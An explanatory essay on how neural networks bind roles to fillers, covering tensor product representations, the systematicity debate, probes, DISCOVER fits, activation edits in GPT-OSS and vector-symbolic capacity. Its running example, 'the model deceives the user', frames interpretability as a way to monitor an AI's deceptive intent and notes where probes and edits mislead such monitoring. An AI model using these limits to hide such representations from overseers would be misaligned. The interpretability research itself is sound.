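In *Language of Thought*, Aydede sets out the two conditions that Fodor and Pylyshyn think an explanation of systematicity must meet. Complex representations must be built compositionally from simpler ones, and the processes that operate on them must be causally sensitive to that structure. A neural network that fails these conditions cannot explain systematicity, while one that meets them merely implements a symbolic system, much as machine code implements a program written in a higher-level language.

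TPRs were meant to escape the dilemma. A network that forms outer products can bind any filler to any role without storing a string of symbols, so if it can represent that Jack loves Jill, it can also represent that Jill loves Jack. Fodor and McLaughlin argued against this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991; first published 1990).

Fodor and McLaughlin count something as a classical constituent of a whole only if it is physically present whenever the whole is. For example, nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". The user's vector, (0, 1), fails this condition because it is neither a row nor a column of T, although the model's vector happens to appear as a row. The definition cannot settle much by itself. Their argument depends mainly on what they infer from it, which is that a constituent that is not present cannot cause anything, so no process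 can be sensitive to it.

Aydede finds almost no argument for that inference beyond a rhetorical "how else?". Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if the analysis is right.

The inference is wrong as a claim about what is possible, as the small example shows. An alarm connected to T could compute the first entry of the top row minus 0.75 times the second, which is the part of the unbinding calculation that detects the model as agent. The alarm outputs 1 when the model deceives the user and 0 when the user deceives the model. If the model deceives itself, the top row is (1.6, 0.8) and the alarm still outputs 1, so it responds to the agent and ignores the patient. It is therefore at least as sensitive to structure as a symbolic program that checks the subject of a sentence.

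Smolensky proved that a suitable readout exists for every role, but this does not imply that a given network contains one. Fodor and McLaughlin were right to be suspicious on this narrower point.

They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. T is the model as agent plus the user as patient, but it also equals (1, 0.6) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 0.8) ⊗ (0, 1), which has different fillers and one different role. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that "Jack loves Jill" could also be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but the machinery that reads the string rules this out, and the unbinding machinery in a tensor product network rules out alternative decompositions in the same way. This is a good answer for a network that someone has designed. In a trained network nobody has specified the fillers and roles, so the right decomposition depends on how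 later layers read the vector.

Fodor and McLaughlin's remaining objection was that networks do not have to be systematic. One could wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent some unrelated sentence, or even *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general but not of tensor product networks, which can represent "b loves a" without extra wiring if they can represent "a loves b". Symbolic programs in general do not have to be systematic either, since a programmer can write a grammar that accepts "Jack loves Jill" and rejects "Jill loves Jack". If a network learned its own representations, neither side can know in advance whether it is systematic, so one has to test whether it handles familiar words in roles where they never appeared during training.

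The remaining charge is that the network merely implements a symbolic system. Guarini holds that a network does this only if the symbolic description gives a complete and precise account of what the network does. The shortcut readout (1, 0.6) shows how such a description can fall short, because no grammar has a sentence whose subject is the model plus 0.6 of the user. Aydede, by contrast, holds that a network that meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions has a language of thought, however it stores the parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample. The exchange went on for years. McLaughlin (1997) published a reply, *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, and Fodor (1997) maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution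 still did not work.

Much of this later argument is about what should be called "classical", which someone overseeing an AI system can leave open. They still have to answer the question about causes, because it arises again when they use the usual tools for reading activations.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

Zhang and McCoy point out that a linear probe is the same kind of map as unbinding. Both multiply an activation by fixed numbers to find what fills a role. Training a probe to name the agent amounts to searching for an unbinding vector by trial and error. If the probe succeeds, such a vector exists, which is no more than Smolensky's proof showed. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint therefore also applies to probes: being able to recover the agent from the activation does not make the agent a cause of what the network does next.

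Suppose an activation contains T, and the next layer reads it only by multiplying it by (1, 0.5). This vector has an inner product of 1 with both roles, so the result is

T(1, 0.5) = (1, 0.6 + 0.4) = (1, 1) = model + user

The reversed sentence also gives (1, 1), so the rest of the network receives only a bag of concepts and must treat the two sentences alike. A probe on the same activation would still identify the agent correctly every time, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the network tracks who deceives whom.

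As with any feature, only an intervention can show whether a network uses the binding. One replaces T with the tensor for the reversed sentence, leaves everything else unchanged, and asks the network who is being deceived. If the network uses the binding, its answer should change from the user to the model. In the network that reads T through (1, 0.5), nothing would change. One has to predict the specific answer beforehand, because a large enough edit to an activation will usually change the output somehow. Edits of the same size in other directions should not produce the predicted answer. McCoy and colleagues report successful edits of this kind in a large language model.

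The edit must also go in the right direction, which is often not the direction the probe used. To replace the model with the user as agent and leave the patient alone, one can add (user − model) ⊗ agent. Someone who had only the probe might add (user − model) ⊗ (1, −0.75) instead. Unbinding the patient would then give about (0.94, 0.06), so the edit would have changed the patient from the user to something very close to the model. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports that the best vector for predicting a network's behaviour is not the best one for steering it. They suspect that networks store several copies of the same feature. The example shows that overlap between roles is enough to cause the mismatch.

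A successful edit would answer the objection about causes, but only for the network and task tested. It would not make the binding a constituent in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense, since their definition requires the parts to be physically present. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the binding at all, or it may use a second copy in another layer or at another token instead.

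## Evidence that trained networks use role-filler codes

Smolensky designed his tensors by hand, so they show only that a network could store structure in this way. McCoy and colleagues test whether trained networks do so with a method called DISCOVER, which fits a tensor product representation to a network's vectors, replaces the vectors with this approximation, and checks whether the network still works. DISCOVER tries to rebuild the whole activation from the words, whereas a probe extracts one fact from the activation.

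### Replacing an encoder with a formula

Suppose a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, has learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list into a vector E of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from E alone. The researcher chooses the fillers (here the letters) and the roles (some way of numbering positions), and then fits the formula

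E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b until the formula's output is as close to E as possible. In this example, W compresses a table of 400 entries to 64. The decoder then receives the formula's output instead of E, and the score is the share of new lists for which it still produces a fully correct answer.

The method can fail, because the formula is rigid. If roles count from the left, for instance, it must satisfy

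E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

since the first Q and both copies of S cancel. Nothing forces a trained network to obey this equation, and the reversing network evidently doesn't, because left-to-right roles gave a poor approximation. Roles that count from the right did much better, as one would expect for reversal. Bidirectional roles, which record both counts, scored at least 99.98% in all ten copies of the network. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a bag of letters, did badly.

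McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of network and three list tasks, and the bidirectional formula averaged at least 97.3% in every case. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours always did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional ones, so the number of adjustable parameters does not explain the good fits. The most useful control was a fourth task, sorting letters alphabetically, for which the input order is irrelevant. The bag of letters worked reasonably well on networks trained to sort, so the networks seem to have relied on order mainly when their task required it.

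Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). It worked very well on networks trained on artificial lists, but they warned that the usual ways of training sentence encoders might not produce robust structure. In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues let the method learn its own roles and used the fitted formula to edit a network's vectors.

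### What seven language models store at a period

A large language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector of the period, the first token at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. They took it from five layers in each of seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

To check that this vector contains the sentence, they trained separate decoders to reproduce the sentence from it. The decoders were perfect on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Their accuracy was usually above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% on sentences with varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as failure. The decoders were then given the formula's vectors instead. Three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for a perfect score on the simple sentences,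 and bidirectional roles gave scores close to those of the real vectors on lists.

The varied sentences let the team compare roles based on a word's bidirectional position with roles based on its grammatical position, defined by its path to the main verb in a parse of the sentence. Bidirectional roles did substantially better. Having the decoders write words in order might have favoured these roles, so the team trained new decoders to write out the parse, but bidirectional roles still did better.

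This matters when trying to identify a sentence's agent from the activation at its final period. In "the model deceived the user", the second word is the deceiver, but in "the user was deceived by the model", it is the victim. A readout that unbinds the second position to find the deceiver would incorrectly return "user" for the passive sentence.

On the varied sentences, the decoders often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones they had been trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the formula exactly implements a role-filler structure that the model implements imperfectly. That is plausible, but the formula also has the advantage of receiving the correct words and positions as input, and fitting it to 200,000 sentences averages out the peculiarities of each one. The result is good evidence that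 the decoders rely on the role-filler part of the activation, but it doesn't show whether the rest is noise or information that the formula leaves out.

### Replacing the whole input of GPT-OSS

The period experiment could not show that a language model itself uses the structure, because those decoders were new networks. The team therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks: arithmetic with two operations, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They fitted one formula per layer and used the formulas to replace the vectors of all input tokens that varied between prompts, in every layer. GPT-OSS then had to answer from the replacements.

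They compared five hypotheses about what a token's vector holds. For the token "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", these were:

| Roles | Assumed contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | the, spy and helped, all with the same role |
| Own position | helped, with its position so far |
| All positions | the, spy and helped, each with its position so far |
| Own task role | helped as verb |
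| All task roles | the as subject's article, spy as subject noun, helped as verb, each marked as stored at the verb |

The last scheme did best on all six tasks. With it, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. GPT-OSS alone scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the other tasks. The schemes in which each token stores only itself did worse, so a token's vector apparently holds several bound pairs at once.

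The formula replaces only the stored question. GPT-OSS still uses its own layers to work out each word of the answer, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that it computes tensor products anywhere.

The inputs were also unusually regular. Every prompt followed a template and used single-token words, and the researchers wrote the rules that gave each token its role. In arithmetic, a number's role included the operators before it. Such rules seem very hard to write for an email or a long chain of reasoning. The obvious next step is to learn the roles, as Soulos and colleagues did, but the researchers deliberately avoided this in the 2026 experiments so they could study how the network stores features separately from which features it stores.

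### Editing one binding at a time

Swapping one bound pair for another should work in a trained network too, if its activations are sums of such pairs. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, for example, one computes

E′ = E(Q M Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

and the network should then behave as though it had read Q M U. This worked almost perfectly on the list networks. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 0.903.

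Some edits changed a filler. Given −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a filler to a new role. An edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make GPT-OSS respond as if the economists had been polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% for prepositional phrases in the present-tense task.

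Bidirectional positions had fitted the sentence tasks nearly as well as grammatical roles, so these edits might have changed only the words' linear positions. The team tested this with edits that make the same linear change but different grammatical changes. For example, moving "popular" to just before "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". When the team applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence, success in the present-tense task fell from 100% to zero. With relative clauses, some mismatched edits still worked up to 61% of the time, so linear position probably plays some part too.

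The edits also had to cover several tokens. Changing only the target word's vector was nearly enough to replace a filler, but it worked much less well for changing a role. The network seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and structural information across the tokens that follow.

For GPT-OSS on these tasks, the edits answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection about causes, but they don't show which binding scheme the network uses.

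### Why a good fit does not identify the scheme

Binding a filler to a fixed role multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so the formula can be written as A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + … + b, which is the one-matrix-per-position scheme with a constant added. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major vector-symbolic architectures are also special cases of this formula. DISCOVER should therefore succeed on a network that uses any of them, so its success doesn't show which one the network uses.

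The formula can even fit a code with no shared parts. If the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are words, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, training can give every word-role pair its own unrelated direction. The simple period sentences used 96 words and filler vectors of 100 entries, so the filler vectors were large enough for this. A separate test on pairs withheld from the fit is needed to rule it out, and most of the networks passed that test.

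A probe's high accuracy can reveal little by itself about how a network organizes information. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, using 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector per square, one per state, and a tensor product to combine them. This probe was also 99% accurate, with 57.5% as many parameters. A generic compression of the separate probes to about the same size was only 85% accurate.

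But the same kind of probe also reached 99% on artificial vectors in which every combination of square and state had its own random direction, so accuracy alone could not distinguish OthelloGPT from a code without shared structure. The geometry of the square vectors did distinguish them. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were its neighbours on the board, clearly more than for the random codes. Edits based on the probe also changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of the game require. Even so, Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores the board as a tensor product.

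### Deriving the usual tools from one formula

If activations have role-filler form, researchers should be able to construct the standard interpretability tools from the fitted formula instead of training each one. Zhang and McCoy tried this on small recurrent networks, three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs.

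The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors (R² above 0.90) but, in the language models' period vectors, more than 60%. A decoder may work without the unexplained variance. In the recurrent networks, the average R² was 0.94, yet the decoders answered correctly from the formula's vectors 99.97% of the time. The unexplained variance still matters to anyone who wants to know everything an activation contains.

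The derivation of a probe makes precise the earlier remark that probing and unbinding are the same kind of map. Let t be the table of bound pairs written out as one long list, so that h = Wt + b. Three steps lead from the activation h to a decision about who fills role j:

1. Undo the output layer: t ≈ W⁺(h − b). Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse when a true one doesn't exist.
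2. Unbind the role. Multiplying the table by the unbinding vector uⱼ is the same as multiplying the list t by a fixed matrix Uⱼ, and it returns the filler fⱼ.
3. Compare fⱼ with every known filler. If F has one filler vector per row, Ffⱼ lists the inner products, and the largest one names the filler.

Each step is linear, so together they make an ordinary linear probe:

scores = FUⱼW⁺h − FUⱼW⁺b

The previous section's table T for "the model plans to deceive the user" can be written as the list (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The probe's weights are (1, −0.75, 0, 0) for "model as agent" and (0, 0, 1, −0.75) for "user as agent". If W leaves T unchanged and b is zero, the scores are 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is correct because the model is the agent and the user is not.

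The first step is the difficult one in practice, because the table for the recurrent networks has 4,096 entries and the activation only 256, so many tables would produce the same activation. Zhang and McCoy use a version of the pseudoinverse that damps unreliable directions, and they tune the damping on activations whose correct tables they know. They say they have no principled explanation of why this works. The constructed probes largely matched trained ones, and in some of the recurrent networks both kinds did poorly at the same list positions. The constructed probes also show how probes for different roles are related, since the subject and object probes use the same F and differ only in Uⱼ.

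The formula implies that analogies can be solved by subtraction. Changing "actor" to "linguist" in the subject position adds W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject) to the activation, so the same offset should work whatever the rest of the sentence is. Adding offsets computed from the formula identified the right sentence at least as often as adding offsets between real activations.

One sparse autoencoder (SAE) was built with a single dictionary entry for each role-filler pair, such as "actor as subject". The table compares it with ordinary SAEs. Quality is the probability that an entry is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't, so 50% is chance.

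| Model | Trained SAE: R² | Quality | SAE built from the TPR: R² | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 73% | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 93% | 0.97 | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 81% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94% | 0.99 | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 94% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.99 | 98% | 0.98 | 99.9% |

The constructed SAEs' advantage in quality is expected, because they start with the list of pairs. SAEs trained with the same list scored between 97% and 99.99%. An SAE can also have a higher R² than the formula it comes from, because its input is the activation it has to reconstruct, while the formula's input is only the words.

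The last tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match. Zhang and McCoy used prompts that start with "the linguist will see the student" or "the actor will see the student" and ask by whom the student will be seen. Instead of copying activations, they used the formula to compute the difference between the two runs' activations. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the computed patches correlated with those of actual patches at 0.9998 for OLMo-2, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.9999 for GPT-OSS, with average errors of about 0.001 or less.

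These numbers are impressive, but the setting is easy because there is only one template and the patched prompts differ in one word. A code that gave each role-filler pair its own unrelated direction would support all four tools equally well, with constant offsets, readable pairs, a perfect dictionary and predictable patches. Only an exploratory test on withheld pairs distinguishes that code from a role-filler code here. The derivations do show that a role-filler code is enough to explain why these tools work.

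### Measuring binding in bits

All these experiments specify in advance which element is the filler and which the role. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much binding information a vector contains without assuming any particular code. They describe a scene by two lists. The feature code F records which features are present, such as red or square, and the object code O records which combinations are present, such as a red square. If Z is the network's representation, its binding information is

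I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before observing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information Z provides about the objects. Some of it comes from knowing only which features are present, since a scene without red has no red squares. Subtracting I(F; Z), the information Z provides about features, leaves the information about how those features are bound.

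To estimate H(O | Z), they train a probe to predict the objects and measure its average error in bits. A weak probe makes the error too large, so the method can underestimate binding but, apart from sampling error, cannot overestimate it. Each test image contains 18 objects, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty about the objects is 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 concern the features.

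The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that computes one vector per image patch and a summary token for the whole image.

| Source and probe | Binding information | Share of the total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
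| All patches, attention probe | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token holds less than half of the binding information, while the patches together hold nearly all of it. A linear probe recovers almost none of the summary token's information beyond features. A quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the vector with each other, recovers nearly as much as a deep network does.

This looks bad for a tensor product with colours as fillers and shapes as roles, because a linear readout should find such pairs. There are only 64 of them, few enough for each to have its own direction. But other roles could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the vector binds features to places:

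red ⊗ place₁ + square ⊗ place₁ + blue ⊗ place₂ + circle ⊗ place₂

Looking up "red" and looking up "square" both return place₁. The inner product of the two results is 1, which shows that the scene contains a red square. For "red" and "circle", the inner product is zero if the places are perpendicular. This calculation is quadratic because it multiplies two readouts of the same vector, and no fixed linear probe can replace it when objects move around. Huang and colleagues found that a probe of nearly this form, the inner product of a colour readout and a shape readout, lost only 2.4 bits compared with an unrestricted quadratic probe. They did not test whether places are the roles.

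Koishigarina and colleagues, by contrast, could read bindings from CLIP's vectors with linear probes. They used simpler scenes and a different network, so the two results don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues also note that they measure what a probe can decode, which may be more than the network uses.

### Three readings of the evidence

Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about what the success of neural networks implies about symbols. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind can do without symbols, and that symbols at best roughly describe what networks do. Implementationalists such as Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Smolensky proposed an intermediate position, limitivism, according to which networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues,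 who include Smolensky, think their results favour limitivism.

They reject eliminativism, arguing that modern networks lack explicit symbols but develop implicit ones. Their best evidence is the edits to GPT-OSS, since a merely convenient description would not predict the effect of changing one part. An eliminativist can reply that the tasks were selected to suit symbols. A short conventional program would solve each of the six perfectly, and any network that does well on them has to track which item is where. Much of ordinary language is not like that, and the team acknowledges that the experiments don't cover it.

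Their case against implementationalism is that the edits succeeded only 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. This argument seems weaker, because some of the failures may come from errors in the formula rather than from the network deviating from a symbol system. The researchers picked the roles by hand and used the same ones in all 25 layers, although they expect different layers to encode different things.

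A better argument comes from how networks handle familiar words in new positions. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A symbol system with a slot for objects would accept any noun there. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for the combinations in their training data. If so, their representations would be compositional, but their behaviour would fall short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

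Limitivism is consistent with these mixed results, but also with almost any score between chance and perfect. Its predictions would be more specific if it specified the limit, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether that is more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision or less noise. One could fit the same roles to models of increasing size from a single family, or to one model at successive stages of training, to see whether the approximation improves. The seven language models come from seven different families, so their scores can't show whether it does.

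## Binding in a fixed number of dimensions

A tensor product grows with every level of nesting, but a transformer's residual stream has the same width regardless of sentence length. Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) keep the width fixed by compressing the outer product. If a filler and a role have 1,000 entries each, their outer product has a million, which a VSA reduces to 1,000. The result can then serve as a filler in another pair without increasing the width. The compression introduces noise, but one can calculate how much because VSAs use random vectors.

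### Three ways to compress an outer product

Plate, Gayler and Kanerva each chose a different operation:

| Operation | Entry k of the result | Kind of vector | How to unbind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution (Plate) | the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i and j with i + j = k, counting past the end back to the start | random real numbers | convolve with the role's entries in reverse order (approximate) |
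| Elementwise multiplication (Gayler) | aₖbₖ | random +1s and −1s | multiply by the role again (exact) |
| Exclusive-or (Kanerva) | 1 if aₖ and bₖ differ, otherwise 0 | random 0s and 1s | apply exclusive-or with the role again (exact) |

With three entries per vector, circular convolution gives

c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂

c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

Each of the nine entries of the outer product appears in exactly one sum. Elementwise multiplication keeps only a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. Exclusive-or is equivalent to elementwise multiplication if one writes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. After adding vectors, Kanerva's scheme also needs a majority vote in each position to get back to 0s and 1s.

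Elementwise multiplication did well in Mitchell and Lapata's phrase tests, where the product of two word vectors resembled both of them. Word counts are never negative, so the product was large wherever both words had high counts. When the entries have random signs instead, the product is nearly perpendicular to both vectors, which *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) lists as a requirement for binding. If a network bound roles this way, someone looking for a general "model" direction would find almost no trace of it in "model as deceiver" without first unbinding the role.

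All three operations are commutative, so if ∗ stands for any of them, deceive ∗ model ∗ user is the same vector as deceive ∗ user ∗ model. Separate role vectors solve this for a single event, as in model ∗ deceiver + user ∗ deceived, but not for nested roles. Since left ∗ right = right ∗ left, the left branch of the right branch gets the same role as the right branch of the left branch. With vectors of +1s and −1s, left ∗ left is a vector of ones, so a word two steps down the left side of a tree is represented as if it had no role.

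Gayler's scheme therefore includes a permutation, which rearranges the entries of a vector. Let ρ move every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front, and let model = (1, 1, −1, 1) and user = (1, −1, −1, 1). Then

model ∗ user = user ∗ model = (1, −1, 1, 1)

model ∗ ρ(user) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

user ∗ ρ(model) = (1, −1, −1, −1)

and the order matters. A tree needs two permutations, one for left and one for right, which must give different results depending on which comes first. Permuting a vector is the same as multiplying it by a particular matrix, so this brings back the one-matrix-per-position scheme with unusually simple matrices.

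### How crosstalk grows

Suppose we add up N bound pairs whose vectors have D random entries of +1 or −1:

S = r₁ ∗ f₁ + r₂ ∗ f₂ + … + r_N ∗ f_N

To find the filler of the first role, we multiply S by r₁. Since r₁ ∗ r₁ is all ones, this gives

r₁ ∗ S = f₁ + r₁ ∗ r₂ ∗ f₂ + … + r₁ ∗ r_N ∗ f_N

Everything after f₁ is crosstalk. The inner product of this vector with f₁ is D, from f₁ itself, plus a contribution from each of the other N − 1 pairs. Each contribution is a sum of D terms that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean zero and variance D. Together the N − 1 contributions have a standard deviation of √((N − 1)D), and the correct match stands above the noise by

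D / √((N − 1)D) = √(D/(N − 1))

For D = 4,096, a common width for a language model, that is about 21 standard deviations with 10 pairs, 6.4 with 100 and 3.2 with 400.

Whether 3.2 is enough depends on the list of candidates. The reader compares the noisy vector with every known filler and picks the largest inner product. A wrong filler has an average inner product of zero, with about the same noise as the right one. It will seldom win by itself, but a long list gives chance many opportunities. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, express the probability of picking the right filler out of K as

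p = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(K − 1) dh, with s = √(D/N)

Here h is the noise in the correct match, φ is the bell curve, and Φ(h + s) is the probability that one wrong candidate falls short. For large N, it makes no difference whether one divides by N or N − 1. With D = 4,096, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Stored pairs | 27 candidates | 3,000 candidates | 50,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
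| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 400 | 86% | 37% | 16% |

So 400 pairs are tolerable if the fillers are letters of the alphabet but hopeless if they are the words of a language. Still, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate fillers. By a slightly pessimistic approximation in the same work, an error rate of 1% requires about 48 dimensions per stored pair for 3,000 candidates and about 75 for 3 million.

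### How much a vector can hold

Plate estimated in 1993 that such a memory stores at least 0.16 bits per dimension. Frady and colleagues found that this was too low, and their formula gives a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits for an alphabet of 27 symbols and over 0.5 for very large alphabets. Earlier estimates considered only memories in which almost every retrieval succeeds, but the maximum occurs when more retrievals fail. With 27 symbols and 4,096 dimensions, a memory of 100 pairs stores about 0.12 bits per dimension. A memory of 400 pairs stores about 0.34, although one retrieval in seven then fails. The more cautious figure is the relevant one for applications that require every answer to be right, such as safety monitoring.

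The same formula described Gayler's permutations, Plate's convolution, a complex-number version of Plate's scheme, and binding by random orthogonal matrices, and simulations closely matched it in each case. The choice of binding operation hardly affects storage capacity, so measuring a network's capacity would apparently be no better than a good fit for identifying its binding scheme.

*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) measured differences between schemes in storing sums of vectors from a list of 1,000. The complex version and one with sparse binary vectors did especially well. Part of the complex version's advantage comes from how one counts dimensions, since a complex number takes up as much memory as two real ones. Frady and colleagues count it as two dimensions.

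Clarkson and colleagues later gave proofs where earlier work had relied on approximations. For sums of key-value pairs that are rounded back to +1s and −1s, they prove that a number of dimensions proportional to N log(K/δ) is enough to test whether a given pair is present, where K is now the number of symbols and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The rounding has to wait until all the pairs have been added. Adding ten random vectors and rounding once gives a result that agrees with the first vector in about 62% of positions, but rounding after every addition lowers the agreement to 50.1%, where chance is 50%. A residual stream avoids this particular loss because each layer adds to it without rounding.

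A better readout can also reduce crosstalk. Frady and colleagues replaced plain unbinding with the linear readout that has the smallest average error, which accounts for overlaps between the stored vectors. This helped when the number of items times the number of symbols was less than roughly the number of dimensions. Methods that clean up the recovered vector or search for all its parts together can improve recovery further.

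### Trained vectors are not random

The derivation of √(D/(N − 1)) assumes that all entries of all vectors are independent. Trained vectors violate this assumption in several ways, and the effects of some violations are easy to calculate.

If two fillers have similar meanings, such as "user" and "customer", and the cosine between their vectors is c, telling them apart in D dimensions is as hard as telling unrelated fillers apart in (1 − c)D dimensions. For c = 0.9, a space of 4,096 dimensions is equivalent to one of about 410. With 100 stored pairs, the chance of mistaking one filler for the other is then 7.5%, compared with about 3 in a million for two unrelated fillers. Such a mistake may be harmless, since a user and a customer are often the same person.

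Similar roles cause a worse error, which adding dimensions doesn't reduce. As with the shortcut for tensor products, multiplying by one role vector also returns part of the filler of any overlapping role. Unequal strengths also cause trouble because noise grows with the square of a pair's strength, so one pair at strength 10 adds as much noise as 100 pairs at strength 1.

Concepts also don't occur in random combinations. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. When 99 of them interfere with a readout, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.16 times the signal. If all 99 errors had the same sign, the total would be about 1.5 times the signal. Shi and colleagues report a theorem that a single linear map needs nearly k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, to read every possible combination of k active features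 accurately. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the vector needs only about k log(d/k) dimensions, where d is the total number of features.

Training can also make use of the lack of randomness. Two features that never occur together can share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, with almost no interference. In one toy model that Shi and colleagues describe, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share. A network would presumably represent very common concepts like important ones, since errors on them add more to the training loss. The random-vector formula is therefore more useful as a reference curve than as a limit, and a trained network's measured errors may fall above or below it.

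### Computing takes more room than storing

A network must also compute with what it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which each of m features is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network must determine whether both features in each pair are present. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing x₁ + x₂ − 1 and setting negative results to zero. Covering every pair this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

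Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from their sum, so a neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, they average the neurons that receive both. Other features seldom disturb this average if few are present at once. By the paper's theorem, about √m neurons are enough when the inputs are themselves in superposition, again ignoring logarithms, though the abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). Errors build up over many layers, so they insert layers that correct them. A network of width d can then imitate logical circuits about d^1.5 wide.

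They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise conjunction linearly readable without any training. A probe that detects "deceive and user" in a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) may therefore have found something that the layer never learned. A conjunction is also not a binding, since a red circle next to a blue square satisfies "red and square" even though there is no red square.

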